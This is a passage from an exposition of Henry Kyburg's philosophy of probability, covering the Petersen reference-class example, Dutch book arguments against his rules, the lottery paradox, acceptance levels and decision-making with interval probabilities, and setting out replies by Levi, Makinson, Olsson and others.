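The effect is clearer if the person is about to learn only whether the Malmö rate is .95. If it is, the probability of h rises to .95. If it isn't, "d1 or d2" is left, and the probability stays at .9. So the person knows that the probability may rise and cannot fall, yet doesn't raise it now.

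Levi's own policy avoids this by using the narrowest class to which Petersen is known to belong, which gives [.85, .95] at the start and [.85, .91] after learning "d1 or d2". Each probability function that Levi allows changes by conditionalization, so the whole set does too. The drawback is that the national rate of .9 no longer has any influence.

Kyburg's *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* attacks this policy in reply. He grants that if someone draws Petersen at random from among Swedes, 90% of whom are Protestants, the chance that Petersen is a Protestant is .9. But he argues that the principle behind this step yields trivial results when applied generally. This is probably the familiar trouble with always using the narrowest class. The draw also picked a man from a particular street with a particular birthday, and since nobody knows what proportion of such men are Protestants, the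 probability is [0, 1].

Levi can reply that a person may disregard a detail after learning that it makes no difference to the chance. This reply works for coins, since we have good reason to think that the day of the week doesn't affect how they land. But hardly anyone knows that a man's street has no connection with his religion. Kyburg's complaint seems right about Petersen's street, for which no statistics exist, but weaker about Malmö, for which the person has three definite figures.

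### Bets called off and bets made later

The usual argument for conditionalization is that people who plan to change their probabilities in some other way would accept, one by one, a set of bets that together bring a certain loss. Such a set is called a Dutch book. David Lewis devised this argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Kyburg's rules expose a person to something close to this. Suppose the person will learn tomorrow whether the Malmö rate is .95. Today an opponent buys from them, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if Petersen is a Protestant. If the rate turns out to be .95, the opponent sells the ticket back for 95 cents, and otherwise for 90. The person loses 5 cents or breaks even. The opponent only needs to know Kyburg's rules and needs no special information about Petersen.

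To make the loss certain, the opponent needs a side bet on the answer. Someone who gave d3 a probability of exactly .2 would consider it fair to receive 4 cents if d3 is true and pay 1 cent if it is false. With this bet added, the person loses 1 cent either way. But no frequency is available for d3, so its probability on Kyburg's theory is [0, 1], and the person has no reason to accept a side bet at any odds. Lewis's argument in its strict form therefore fails against Kyburg.

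The remaining problem is awkward, because the person made trades that could lose money and could not gain any. Kyburg can point out that his probabilities only set limits on prices. Nobody has to sell at 90 cents, and a person who sees where the trades lead can decline them. That is true, but the person then needs some guide to trading besides the probabilities.

As Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, the theorems behind the argument also assume that any two different things the person might learn are incompatible. Without this assumption, some people who don't conditionalize are immune to sure loss. The assumption fails for the whole table of things that the person might learn about Malmö, since d1 is consistent with "d1 or d2". This helps Kyburg only a little, because the opponent who asks whether the rate is .95 needs just two incompatible answers.

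Kyburg's main reply is that the argument for conditionalization treats two kinds of bet alike. In the first, a person bets on h today, and both sides cancel the bet if T turns out to be false. In the second, the person waits to learn T and then bets on h. The price of the first bet depends on what the person knows today. The price of the second depends on a body of knowledge that includes T, which may require a different reference class.

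Kyburg needs this distinction because, if the person set today's prices for called-off bets at the probabilities in the table, an opponent could arrange the following trades, all on the same day. Every ticket pays $1 if Petersen is a Protestant, and the figures give the cents the person receives or pays in each case.

| The person's trade | d1 true | d2 true | d3 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 3 tickets at 90 cents | +270 | +270 | +270 |
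| Buys 2 at 90, called off unless d1 or d2 | −180 | −180 | 0 |
| Buys 2 at 90, called off unless d1 or d3 | −180 | 0 | −180 |
| Sells 1 at 85, called off unless d1 | +85 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys 1 at 91, called off unless d2 | 0 | −91 | 0 |
| Buys 1 at 95, called off unless d3 | 0 | 0 | −95 |
| Total | −5 | −1 | −5 |

In each column, the person has sold as many valid tickets as they have bought, so the loss is certain whatever Petersen's religion is. No side bet on d1, d2 or d3 is needed.

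To avoid this, the person has to take today's prices for called-off bets from a single probability function. Kyburg proved a theorem about his intervals which implies that such a function exists for any one body of knowledge. For example, the weights .3, .5 and .2 for d1, d2 and d3 give h a probability of .9. A ticket on h that is called off unless "d1 or d2" is true is then priced at 88.75 cents. If the person later learns "d1 or d2", the price of a ticket on h will be 90 cents. Kyburg's view allows this difference because the two prices are for different bets.

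The two prices agree whenever the new evidence doesn't change the statistical model in use. In the virus test example, the doctor already knows the frequency of every combination of infection and result, so after a positive result the doctor only has to look at one part of a known class. Kyburg regarded Bayes' theorem as uncontroversial in such cases. By contrast, learning that the Malmö rate is .95 changes the relevant class from Swedes to residents of Malmö.

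This reply is most convincing when the evidence is surprising. Suppose someone assumes that the flips of a coin are independent, and the first hundred alternate perfectly between heads and tails. It would be foolish to keep assuming independence just because one had assumed it before the flips. A Bayesian who had given alternation zero probability could not learn it by conditionalization and would have to revise the model in some other way.

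But in the case of the residents of Malmö, the person already knows which answers are possible, which class each answer will select and which probability will result. Levi's argument in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002) applies to just this situation. It starts from the Sure Thing Principle: if every available option has the same payoff in some state, the size of that payoff should not affect which option the person prefers. A bet that is called off if T is false has this structure, because in that state nobody gains or loses anything, whichever option the person chose. Learning T eliminates a state that already made no difference to the choice. If eliminating it leaves the person's preferences unchanged, the new probability of h must equal the old probability of h given T.

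Kyburg has to deny that the preferences should stay the same, and he does so because knowing T can make a different frequency relevant. Levi allows something similar, but he describes it as a change in the person's confirmational commitment, and in his theory a person who keeps the same commitment has to conditionalize. Kyburg cannot appeal to such a change, because his rule is fixed and the person who moves from .9 to .9 or .95 follows it throughout.

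Levi also restricts how a commitment may change. Someone who doubts a prior shouldn't simply replace it with another, since that begs the question against whoever defends the first. The person should move to a state that permits both priors, and any others in contention, and then look for reasons to rule some out. So Levi thinks probabilities must sometimes be indeterminate. He keeps the rest of Bayesian theory, which he calls weak Bayesianism, and thinks Kyburg discards something worth keeping when he rejects conditionalization.

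### One ball from an unknown urn

Levi uses two urns to illustrate his complaint about starting from ignorance. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone chooses an urn by an unknown method and draws one ball blindfolded. The draw is a winner if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D. Whichever urn is in use, 90% of draws are winners.

The ball is black, so it is a winner if and only if it came from urn C. The class of black draws is narrower than the class of all draws, but the rate of winners in it could be anything from 0 to 1, so under the strength rule the probability that the ball is a winner stays at .9. A single ball has therefore moved the probability that the urn is C from [0, 1] to exactly .9. A Bayesian would get .9 only from a prior of exactly .5 for urn C. A prior of .1 gives .5, and .01 gives about .08.

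Levi compares Kyburg's theory with Fisher's fiducial argument and says both have "the dubious merit of promising something for nothing". The charge is a little unfair, since the .9 comes from knowledge of what both urns contain. Anyone who guesses C on black and D on white will be right nine times out of ten, however the urn is chosen. But this rate is for all draws together, and it may not hold among draws of one color. If the urn is always D, the guesser is right about every white ball and wrong about every black one. An opponent who knows this, and who sees the color before deciding whether to bet, can offer bets only on black balls and win every time.

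Under Kyburg's rules, knowledge about how the urn is chosen changes the probability if that knowledge is definite enough. If people choose C at least 60% of the time, then among black draws the urn is C at least .54/.58 of the time, or about .93. This conflicts with .9 and replaces it. If we know only that people choose C between 20% and 80% of the time, the range for black draws is about [.69, .97], which includes .9, so the answer remains .9. So .9 is a good answer only for someone who has no idea how often people use each urn and no reason to suspect an opponent who knows.

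### The sufficiency principle

Seidenfeld objected that Kyburg's theory also violates the sufficiency principle, on which much ordinary statistical practice depends. A statistic is a number calculated from the data, such as the number of heads in a series of coin flips. It is sufficient if, once its value is known, the probabilities of the other details of the data do not depend on the unknown quantity. The number of heads is sufficient for independent flips of a single coin because, given 67 heads in 100 flips, every order is equally probable whatever the coin's bias. According to the principle, two data sets with the same value of a sufficient statistic should lead to the same conclusions.

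Bayesians get the sufficiency principle from conditionalization. Details of the data beyond the sufficient statistic multiply the weight of every hypothesis by the same factor, which cancels out. Kyburg's theory doesn't include conditionalization as a general rule, so nothing in it guarantees the principle.

Kyburg's rules still give the right answer in some cases. Suppose three measurements of a rod are 4.295, 4.300 and 4.320, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is .01, and we want the probability that the rod is shorter than 4.300. The median is 4.300, so the rod is shorter than 4.300 if and only if the median is above the true length, which happens in half of all samples. The mean is 4.305, so the rod is shorter than 4.300 if and only if the mean is more than .005 above the true length, which happens in about 19% of samples. The mean is the sufficient statistic here,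 so the answer should be .19.

Kyburg's specificity rule selects 19% over one half because 19% is the frequency in a smaller class, the samples whose median is .005 below their mean. In these samples, the median is above the true length exactly when the mean is more than .005 above the true length. This happens 19% of the time, as it does among samples in general, because with normal errors the error of the mean is independent of the gap between mean and median. For the rule to select 19%, the list of permitted predicates has to include "samples whose median is .005 below their mean", although it has to exclude the classes that caused trouble for intervals between two readings.

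When the known frequencies are only ranges, the strength rule can break the principle. If urn D instead holds 30 black balls and 70 white, guessing C on black and D on white is right 90% of the time when the urn is C and 70% when it is D. After a black ball, the probability of C is therefore [.7, .9].

Now someone rolls a fair die that has nothing to do with the urns. In a second method, we guess C if the ball is black and the die doesn't show a six, and otherwise we guess D. This method is right exactly 75% of the time whatever the urn, since its frequency of correct guesses is .9 × 5/6 = .75 if the urn is C and 1 − .3 × 5/6 = .75 if the urn is D.

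If the ball is black and the die shows a two, both methods guess C. The second method's .75 lies inside the first method's interval [.7, .9], so the strength rule selects .75. If the die shows a six instead, the second method guesses D, which gives C a probability of .25. But the first method is still right between 70% and 90% of the time among rolls of six, and the specificity rule selects that smaller class, so the probability of C is [.7, .9]. The probability of C therefore depends on the die, even though the color of the ball is sufficient and the die is irrelevant.

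Kyburg could leave the second method off his list of permitted predicates. But statisticians use such rules, because an irrelevant random number lets them give a test an exact error rate. A more principled answer extends his reply about conditionalization. If people are known to choose urn C in two trials out of five, the probability of C after a black ball is .36/.54, or 2/3, whatever the die shows. His theory is guaranteed to respect conditionalization and sufficiency only when the whole statistical model is known. This position is consistent, but it doesn't make it any more reasonable to let a die affect an opinion about an urn.

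### Later assessments

A further example from Levi tells against Kyburg more clearly than either Petersen or the black ball, because the person doesn't start from ignorance about which urn is in use. A fair coin decides between two urns. Urn A, used on heads, holds 90 red balls and 10 blue. Urn B, used on tails, holds one white ball and either 90 red and 9 blue or 80 red and 19 blue. Before the toss, the probability of red is [.85, .9], the average of what the two urns would give. The probability of white is .005, and that of blue is [.095, .145]. (Levi prints .195 for the last figure, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

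The coin lands tails, so the ball will come from urn B, where the rate for red is .8 or .9. The interval [.8, .9] contains [.85, .9], so the strength rule keeps [.85, .9]. For white, the rate in urn B is exactly .01, which conflicts with .005 and replaces it. The person now uses urn B to assess white, but assesses red as if the coin had not landed. They may pay 85 cents for a ticket on red, although they know that either 80% or 90% of the balls in the urn are red. The figure of .85 came from combining the rates for urns A and B, and it is hard to see what could justify keeping it now that urn A has been ruled out.

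Levi nevertheless doesn't claim to have refuted Kyburg. He notes that Kyburg was already willing to give up the requirement that people accept everything that follows from what they accept, so violating conditionalization is unlikely to deter him. Levi also admits that weak Bayesians like himself still have to explain how people should change their confirmational commitments, while Kyburg doesn't have to, because he has one fixed rule. Levi thinks that people should settle on prior probabilities in the context of a particular inquiry. He concedes that appeals to context "can be the refuge of the philosophical scoundrel" unless one specifies how context determines the priors, which he leaves for later.

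Levi offers no general method for ruling out priors. This matters most for a coin of unknown make, because a person who follows Levi has to rule out some priors before they can learn anything from the flips.

Howson (2012), a Bayesian, also strongly endorses much of Kyburg's complaint that advocates of subjective probability use Dutch book arguments indiscriminately. In *Modelling uncertain inference*, he defends another version of Bayesian theory, which he finds in Frank Ramsey and in some of de Finetti's writings, that treats the laws of probability as a logic. This explains well why a person's probabilities at one time should fit together. It seems to offer less support for conditionalization, because changing one's mind between Monday and Tuesday is not inconsistent in the way that holding two contradictory opinions on Monday is. Getting from Monday's conditional probability to Tuesday's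 probability also requires assuming that the conditional probability hasn't changed, an assumption Kyburg rejects for cases like Petersen's.

Conditionalization gives odd results when people combine it with known frequencies, a difficulty that *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* examines. Kyburg's example of choosing ice cream by tossing a coin can illustrate the problem. Suppose a person has a credence of .9 that they will choose chocolate and .5 that a fair coin will land tails, and regards the two as independent. The person then learns only that they will choose chocolate if and only if the coin lands tails. Their credence was .45 that both would happen and .05 that neither would. After conditionalizing, their credence in chocolate and their credence in tails are both .45/.50, or .9, even though the coin is fair.

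Whether this is absurd depends on how the person found out. If a friend has watched both the toss and the dessert and reports that they matched, .9 is reasonable, because the person's known fondness for chocolate is evidence about the toss. If the person has decided to let the coin choose, both probabilities should be .5. Bayesians can explain the difference, because someone who learns of the decision learns more than that two statements match, and the extra information undermines the old credence in chocolate. Kyburg's rules give .5 in the second case without needing this explanation. They also give .5 in the first case unless the person has a record of past desserts, because his theory does not allow a credence of .9 that isn't based on a frequency.

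## Accepting uncertain statements and the lottery paradox

Conditionalizing on a test result requires giving that result a probability of 1, and using Kyburg's rules requires accepting some frequencies, which usually come from samples and could be wrong. Either way, we need to know when a person may take an uncertain statement for granted.

A Bayesian can reply that nobody ever has to accept an uncertain statement. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to update probabilities on evidence that remains uncertain, so a person could give every empirical statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Kyburg grants this in principle but thinks it hopeless for all but the most trivial subjects. Someone who measures a rod with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of .01 ignores the possibility that the reading is off by more than .05, which has a probability below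 one in a million. They also don't keep the data behind the error distribution, though the distribution's true mean may be .000001 rather than 0. Engineers use the law that the forces on a body at rest add up to zero, and nobody attaches a probability to it.

Doyle (1994), in *Inference and Acceptance*, agrees that a realistic theory of belief needs acceptance, but he doubts that accepting statements always saves effort. Judea Pearl and others had by then found ways to store large probability distributions compactly by exploiting independence between variables. This objection doesn't undermine Kyburg's point about scientific practice, since scientists still pass on laws and measurements as plain statements.

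### Acting as if a statement were true

In 1946 the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that to believe a statement fully is to act as if it were true whenever its truth matters. Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser objected in 1964 that no sane person fully believes anything contingent in this sense. Anyone would refuse a bet that wins them a trifling prize if the statement is true but kills them if it is false. In *Full Belief*, Kyburg keeps Braithwaite's idea but limits it to a range of stakes.

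Whether we act as if a statement were true depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, not on the size of the stakes. In Kyburg's example, a disease kills almost every child who catches it, while pigs nearly always recover. A new drug cures the disease, and the probability that it is safe is about .8 for both children and pigs. We would give it to the sick children but not to the sick pigs. Much more is at stake for the children, but we act as if the drug were safe for them because they have little to lose.

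Suppose, then, that the most unequal stakes a person expects to face are 99 to 1. Someone who bets against a statement S can win at most $99 for each $1 risked. If the probability of S is P, the expected gain in dollars is

99(1 − P) − P,

which is positive only when P is below .99. Above that level, no bet against S that the person might meet is worth taking, so they may as well treat S as true. The level of acceptance is therefore .99, and by the same reasoning a statement with a probability below .01 counts as false.

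For example, a person who accepts at this level that a car will start will do something that gains $1 if it starts and costs $50 if it doesn't. If the possible loss is $200, the stakes are outside the range, and the person has to use the probability itself. They should go ahead only if the probability that the car will start is above 200/201, or about .995.

A level of acceptance also limits how a person can use extreme probabilities. Kyburg says that it makes no sense to bet at 1,000 to 1 based on a frequency that one accepts only at the .99 level, since the chance that the frequency is wrong may be as high as 1 in 100. To take account of a one-in-a-million disaster, a person has to raise the level above .999999, and few statements about the real world are that certain.

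Doyle finds it implausible that a single level should govern a whole context, because some conclusions matter more than others. If Kyburg sets the level by the most unequal stakes in the context, it will be safe for every decision there but too strict for the minor ones. An engineer who faces stakes of 10,000 to 1 over a reactor couldn't take it for granted that the meeting room is free. The engineer could treat the meeting room as a separate context, but that comes close to Doyle's own view that accepting a statement is a decision that depends on what could be gained or lost by believing that particular statement.

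### Evidential and practical knowledge

Kyburg distinguishes two bodies of knowledge that a person accepts. The evidential body contains the statements the person uses as evidence. The practical body contains a statement if and only if its lower probability relative to the evidential body is greater than p, the level of acceptance. The practical body therefore includes all the evidence and many other statements, and people base their decisions on it.

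Kyburg needs separate bodies of knowledge for the evidence and for the statements accepted on the basis of it, because any statement in a consistent body of knowledge has a probability of 1 relative to that body. If newly accepted statements joined the evidence, each would support itself, and no later discovery could lower its probability.

Evidence is uncertain too. Kyburg's typical example is a statement that an object's length is d, give or take r. It counts as evidence because its probability of error is low, so evidence needs its own probability level. To find that level, suppose S1 is a piece of evidence and S is any statement. As far as the person knows, S is true if and only if "S and S1" is true, so the two have the same probability. Any statement in the practical body can therefore be combined with S1, including any other piece of evidence. If two independent pieces of evidence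 each have a probability of exactly e, their conjunction has a probability of e². For this conjunction to have probability p, the level required for practical knowledge, e must be the square root of p. With p = .99, the evidential level is about .995.

The argument for the square root is weaker than it looks, because one can repeat the step. After combining S1 and S2, the person can add a third piece of evidence, then a fourth. Ten independent pieces at the .995 level have a joint probability of only about .95, and a hundred only about .61, but the conjunction still enters the practical body. Kyburg says only that the argument suggests the square root without quite demanding it. It might be better to choose the evidential level based on how many pieces of evidence a person expects to combine.

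### One thousand tickets

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and the level of acceptance is .99. Each ticket has a .999 probability of losing, so a person may accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. If the person may also conjoin the statements they accept, they have to accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose, even though they also accept that one will win.

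Raising the level doesn't help, because one can always imagine a larger lottery. Kyburg presented the paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in his 1961 book. It shows that three principles cannot all hold:

1. A statement is acceptable if its probability is above some level short of 1.
2. If two statements are acceptable, so is their conjunction.
3. No self-contradictory statement is acceptable.

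Kyburg rejects the second principle. He thought the usual alternative, accepting only what is certain, would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. There is also little reason to hold the second principle if acceptance depends on probability. The probability that every ticket in a given group will lose is .998 for two tickets, .991 for nine, and .990 for ten, which is no longer above the level required for acceptance. A person can therefore accept that any given group of nine will lose without having the same grounds for a group of ten. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, recalls that Kyburg called the insistence on conjunction "conjunctivitis".

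The same problem arises with measurements. If errors are normally distributed, a measurement is within three standard deviations of the truth 99.73% of the time, so a person may accept each measurement to that accuracy. After about 1,700 independent measurements, the probability that at least one is off by more than that also passes .99. The person should then accept every measurement and also accept that at least one of them is wrong.

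David Makinson, then a graduate student who didn't know of Kyburg's work, found a similar paradox in 1964 without using numbers. A textbook author believes every statement in the book, but admits in the preface that some errors must remain. Makinson concluded that the author is rational despite holding beliefs that can't all be true.

### Attempts to keep conjunction

Other philosophers tried to keep conjunction by making acceptance harder. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a statement only if it is more probable than any statement that competes with it. In the fair lottery, this rules out predictions about any ticket, since all are equally likely to lose. Kyburg objects that the proposal fails in a slightly unfair lottery. If the chance of winning rises a little from each ticket to the next, the first ticket is the most likely to lose, so the person accepts that it will lose. The second is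 then the most likely to lose among the rest, and so on, until the person accepts that the last ticket will win, even though its chance may be barely more than one in a thousand.

Pollock attributed the paradox to the fact that each ticket's loss makes the others more likely to win. But Kyburg cites Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld's finding that many state lotteries raise the same paradox although their tickets are independent. *Generalizing the lottery paradox* gives a more general reason for doubt. It examines a broad class of formal repairs that let a high probability justify acceptance unless some further condition defeats it, and argues that they all reduce to accepting only what has a probability of 1.

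According to Bacchus and colleagues, David Poole showed that any system of default reasoning must give up some attractive principle, such as closure under conjunction. They also think it entirely reasonable for a lottery ticket holder to live on the assumption that the ticket will lose, and Kyburg's theory permits this.

### What reasoning survives

A person who follows Kyburg can still accept anything that follows from a single accepted statement, because a consequence is at least as probable as the statement that implies it. Someone who accepts that a rod's length is between 4.25 and 4.35 may accept that it is less than 4.40. They may also combine an accepted statement with their evidence. If they accept that Tweety, a bird, can fly, and their evidence includes the fact that her cage has no top, they may conclude that she can get out.

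Arguments from several accepted statements need more care. Kyburg shows that if each of k statements has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε. The conjunction is false only if at least one of the statements is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. The bound holds whether or not the statements are independent.

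Suppose a scientist has rejected two hypotheses, each with a probability of at most .01 that the rejection is a mistake. The conclusion that both are false has a probability of at least .98, so the scientist may take it for granted when the stakes are no more unequal than 49 to 1. Knowing that the two tests are independent would raise .98 only to .9801. Adding the chances of error in this way also shows that no contradiction follows from fewer than 100 statements accepted at the .99 level, although the body of knowledge as a whole is inconsistent.

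A person whose acceptance level is .99 may give answers that sound odd. In a lottery with 150 tickets, this person will say that ticket 1 won't win, because its probability of losing is about .993. Asked whether tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, the person will say, in Kyburg's words, "I don't know; but the probability is thus and so", here about .987.

Makinson describes conjunction as a "lossy" rule, like the compression of a digital image, which is harmless if the picture starts out sharp and one doesn't compress it too often. Writing imp(x) for the improbability of x, or 1 minus its probability, he shows that

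imp(x and y) = imp(x) + imp(y) − imp(x or y).

The loss at each step is therefore at most the improbability of the added statement. Adding a premise can do far more damage. For example, learning that a quarter is dated 1962 overturns the conclusion that it isn't silver. Rohit Parikh and a colleague argued that most extra premises do little harm. Makinson replies that a single unlucky premise can destroy the conclusion, and that an opponent in a debate may choose such a premise on purpose.

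Some rules of inference never take the probability of a conclusion below the level guaranteed by the premises. If a and b are incompatible and each makes x probable to some level, then "a or b" makes x probable to at least that level. One may also conjoin any conclusion with one that is certain. In 1996 James Hawthorne proposed a short list of such rules, and in 2007 he and Makinson conjectured that every such rule with finitely many premises follows from the list. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds refuted this in 2009. One of their rules says that if a, b and c are incompatible with one another, and x is probable to some level given "a or b", given "a or c" and given "b or c", then x is probable to at least that level given "a or b or c". This is correct because taking the three pairs together counts every case exactly twice, but it doesn't follow from Hawthorne's list.

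### Reasoning from an inconsistent database

The evidence, like the conclusions, can be inconsistent, as when a large database contains entries that can't all be true. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from inconsistent premises, which makes such a database useless. Kyburg avoids this by looking at its maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets of entries that would become inconsistent if any other entry were added. If a statement has the same probability interval relative to every such subset, it has that interval relative to the whole database.

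His example is a database that describes a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, but also lists "ticket i loses" for every ticket i. It also records that a is a toss of a coin and that %(heads, toss) = [.49, .51]. If the lottery's description is a single entry, the database has a million and one maximal consistent subsets. One omits the description, and each of the others omits the entry for one ticket. The coin entries play no part in the contradiction, so they belong to every subset, and the probability that a lands heads is still [.49, .51].

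Nothing informative follows about ticket 1, because the subsets have no interval in common. Ticket 1 is certain to win in the subset that omits "ticket 1 loses" and certain to lose in all the others. The database therefore gives no support to "ticket 1 loses", even though it contains that statement.

The rule requires all the subsets to agree, so one exception has as much effect as half a million. The description of the lottery alone gives "ticket 1 loses" a probability of .999999, but adding a million statements, each practically certain, removes this probability. This gives Kyburg another reason to keep conclusions out of the evidence.

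Likewise, if the evidence contained 2,000 measurements and the statement that at least one of them is wrong, no individual measurement would have a probability, and nobody could use any of them. Kyburg avoids this by keeping what a person knows about errors separate from the measurements, in a body of knowledge about observations rather than the things observed.

### Levi's rule for accepting answers

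Levi wanted accepted statements to be consistent and closed under conjunction. On his account, a person accepts a statement as an answer to a question, and chooses the answer by weighing the risk of error against the information gained. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the rule. The person first lists the most specific possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The options are to accept one of these, or a disjunction of several. The value of accepting A is

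Q(A) − qM(A).

Q(A) is the person's credence in A. M(A) is a second probability, which is higher for less informative answers. The number q, between 0 and 1, represents boldness.

In Olsson's example, someone wants to predict the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction. Their credences are .90 for red, .09 for white and .01 for blue, and M is 1/3 for each colour.

| Answer accepted | Value if q = .3 | Value if q = .2 |
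|---|---|---|
| Red | .80 | .83 |
| Red or white | .79 | .86 |
| Red, white or blue | .70 | .80 |

The bolder person predicts red, while the more cautious one accepts only that the liquid will be red or white.

Suppose the question is which of 1,000 lottery tickets will win. Every ticket has a credence and an M of 1/1,000. Levi's rule rejects an answer only if its credence is less than q times its M, which can't happen here because q is never above 1. The person therefore suspends judgement about every ticket. This seems the right answer to that question, and it is consistent.

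But a person could ask instead whether ticket 1 will win or lose. There are then two possible answers, and "ticket 1 will lose" may well be acceptable. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, explains why asking the same question about every ticket doesn't bring the paradox back. The person has to take the questions in turn, and each accepted answer changes the probabilities for the next. In a lottery with a million tickets, a person who accepts anything with a probability of at least .99 can exclude tickets only until 99 are left, because the probability that any given one of them will lose is then 98/99, just under .99.

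This preserves consistency, but the person is now certain that the winner is among 99 particular tickets. At the start, the probability of that was about one in 10,000. If the person had taken the tickets in a different order, they would be certain of something else. Kyburg makes this complaint about any rule that accepts probable statements as long as they remain consistent. Levi can answer that someone who cares which ticket wins should ask that question and suspend judgement. It is still strange that certainty depends on how one divides up the inquiry.

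### Is it rational to accept an inconsistent set?

Olsson objects that if a person's accepted statements are jointly inconsistent, at least one of them is certainly false, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could rationally enter such a state on purpose. He cites a trilemma that Levi put to Kyburg. One can care about avoiding error and reject rules that accept statements for their high probability, or stop caring about error, or say that accepting a statement doesn't remove doubt about it. Luc Bovens and James Hawthorne took the third option in 1999, treating a belief as merely a statement in which a person has high confidence. Olsson replies that such beliefs serve no purpose, because the person never uses them as settled assumptions.

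Kyburg's range of stakes suggests a position between the second and third options. For him, accepting a statement removes doubt about it for some decisions but not for all. Accepted statements are still useful, since a person reasons from them and acts on them within the range. A person can also care about error without avoiding it entirely. Someone who accepts all 1,000 predictions is right about 999 tickets, whereas someone who suspends judgement is right about none.

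One prediction is certain to be wrong, but this doesn't lead to a loss either if the stakes stay within the range. Suppose the person acts on every prediction at the most unequal stakes allowed, risking $99 to gain $1 on each ticket. They gain $999 on the losing tickets and lose $99 on the winner, for a net gain of $900. A bet on the same terms that no ticket will win would certainly lose $99, but Kyburg's theory doesn't allow the person to accept the conjunction of the predictions.

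This defence would also excuse some careless thinkers, since anyone caught in a contradiction could say that each of their beliefs was probable. Makinson offers two criteria for tolerating a known inconsistency: the smallest set of beliefs that produces the contradiction should be large, and removing the inconsistency should have serious drawbacks. Deleting the textbook's admission of error would remove the inconsistency, but it would be overconfident. Deleting enough statements to be sure of the rest would leave a very short book. Checking everything again is worthwhile only until the few mistakes it would still find no longer justify the effort. By contrast, someone who holds two contradictory beliefs should give up at least one of them.

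### Withdrawing what one has accepted

Kyburg's theory needs no special procedure for withdrawing a practical statement. Whether the statement is accepted depends on its probability relative to the evidence, so it is no longer accepted when new evidence lowers that probability enough. For example, if the person learns that Tweety is an ostrich, "Tweety can't fly" replaces "Tweety can fly".

Evidence needs different treatment because it has a probability of 1 relative to itself. *Giving up Certainties* (Kyburg 1991) treats questioning a piece of evidence as a shift of context. The old evidential body of knowledge becomes the practical one, and the person judges its contents against a stricter body of evidence. If the old evidential level was .995, the new one is about .9975.

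Observations also conflict with one another. Suppose two weighings lead a person to accept that an object weighs 23.65 grams, give or take .02, and two later weighings give 23.60, give or take .02. The two ranges don't overlap. The person can put the conflict down to unusually large errors and combine all four readings, which gives about 23.62, give or take .015. They can also conclude that the scale is less precise than they thought, or that they have used two scales with different errors. Or they can stop assuming that the object's weight stays the same.

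This last possibility is clearest with general laws. If someone believes that all swans are white and a student reports a black one, it is reasonable to think that the student made a mistake. After many such reports, keeping the law would mean accepting too many improbable mistakes, and the person should give it up. Kyburg stresses that this change is abrupt, and that the person does not gradually become less sure of the law beforehand.

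Levi also lets a person suspend belief in a law and then decide whether to restore it. When accepted statements contradict one another, he recommends making the retraction that loses the least information. Kyburg objects that "all crows are black" seems to carry more information than "this crow is not black", yet scientists would normally keep the observation and drop the law.

His own test compares how useful each choice is for prediction. People assume that the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Measurements almost never add up exactly, so people can keep this law only if they suppose that nearly every measurement contains some error. But the errors are small, and the law lets people predict the length of any combination of rods without measuring it, so keeping the law gains far more for prediction than it loses.

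For a narrower choice, such as whether to assume that an instrument is working, Kyburg proposes a numerical comparison. The person lists the predictions that matter in the context, counts those that become practically certain under each assumption, and weights each prediction by its reliability. If the person assumes that the instrument works, its strange readings count as errors, which makes predictions about later readings less reliable. Assuming that it is broken removes every prediction that relied on it. The outcome depends on which predictions are listed and how much each kind of error matters. Kyburg thought that a person's purposes should settle both, but he left the method for doing so to later work.

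## Decisions, and a betting contest with Bayesian agents

A person who has accepted some frequencies still has to decide what to do. A Bayesian chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kyburg also calculates expected utilities, but because his probabilities are intervals, an act usually has a range of expected utilities instead of one.

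Suppose the probability that John will go to the movies is again [.6, .7], and someone offers to buy or sell, for 62 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if he goes. If the true frequency is p, buying the ticket gains p − .62 dollars on average, and selling it gains .62 − p. The expected gain is therefore between −2 and +8 cents for buying, between −8 and +2 cents for selling, and zero for declining.

At a price of 55 cents the decision would be easy, because buying would gain between 5 and 15 cents on average. Kyburg's rule is that a person should eliminate dominated acts, where one act dominates another if its expected utility is higher at every frequency that the person's knowledge allows. Suppose two tickets on John's going have the same price, but one pays $1 and the other 90 cents. Their expected payments are 60–70 cents and 54–63 cents. These ranges overlap, but the first ticket is better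 at every frequency, so it dominates the second. A cruder test, called interval dominance, eliminates an act only if its best expectation is below another's worst, so it would keep both tickets.

At 62 cents, no act dominates another. Kyburg mentions some further rules that a person might use, and they give different advice:

- A minimax rule selects the act whose worst expected result is least bad, which here means declining.
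- Minimax regret compares each act with the best act at each frequency. Buying falls short by at most 4 cents (if the frequency is .6, it loses 2 cents where selling would gain 2). Declining falls short by up to 8 cents and selling by up to 16, so the rule selects buying.
- Satisficing allows any act that is good enough. Someone who will tolerate an expected loss of 2 cents may buy or decline.

Kyburg's *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision* (1986) refers readers to Levi for a more developed approach. Levi's rule keeps an act only if it is best at some frequency in the interval. Suppose the price is 65 cents and declining costs 1 cent. At every frequency, either buying or selling at least breaks even, so declining is never best and Levi's rule eliminates it. Kyburg's rule keeps it, because declining is better than buying if the frequency is .6 and better than selling if it is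 .7.

Kyburg did not choose among the further rules. He thought that eliminating dominated acts might be "as far as rationality alone takes us", and that anything more might depend on the particular problem. In a note, he allowed that the whole approach could be wrong-headed and pointed to an alternative by Loui.

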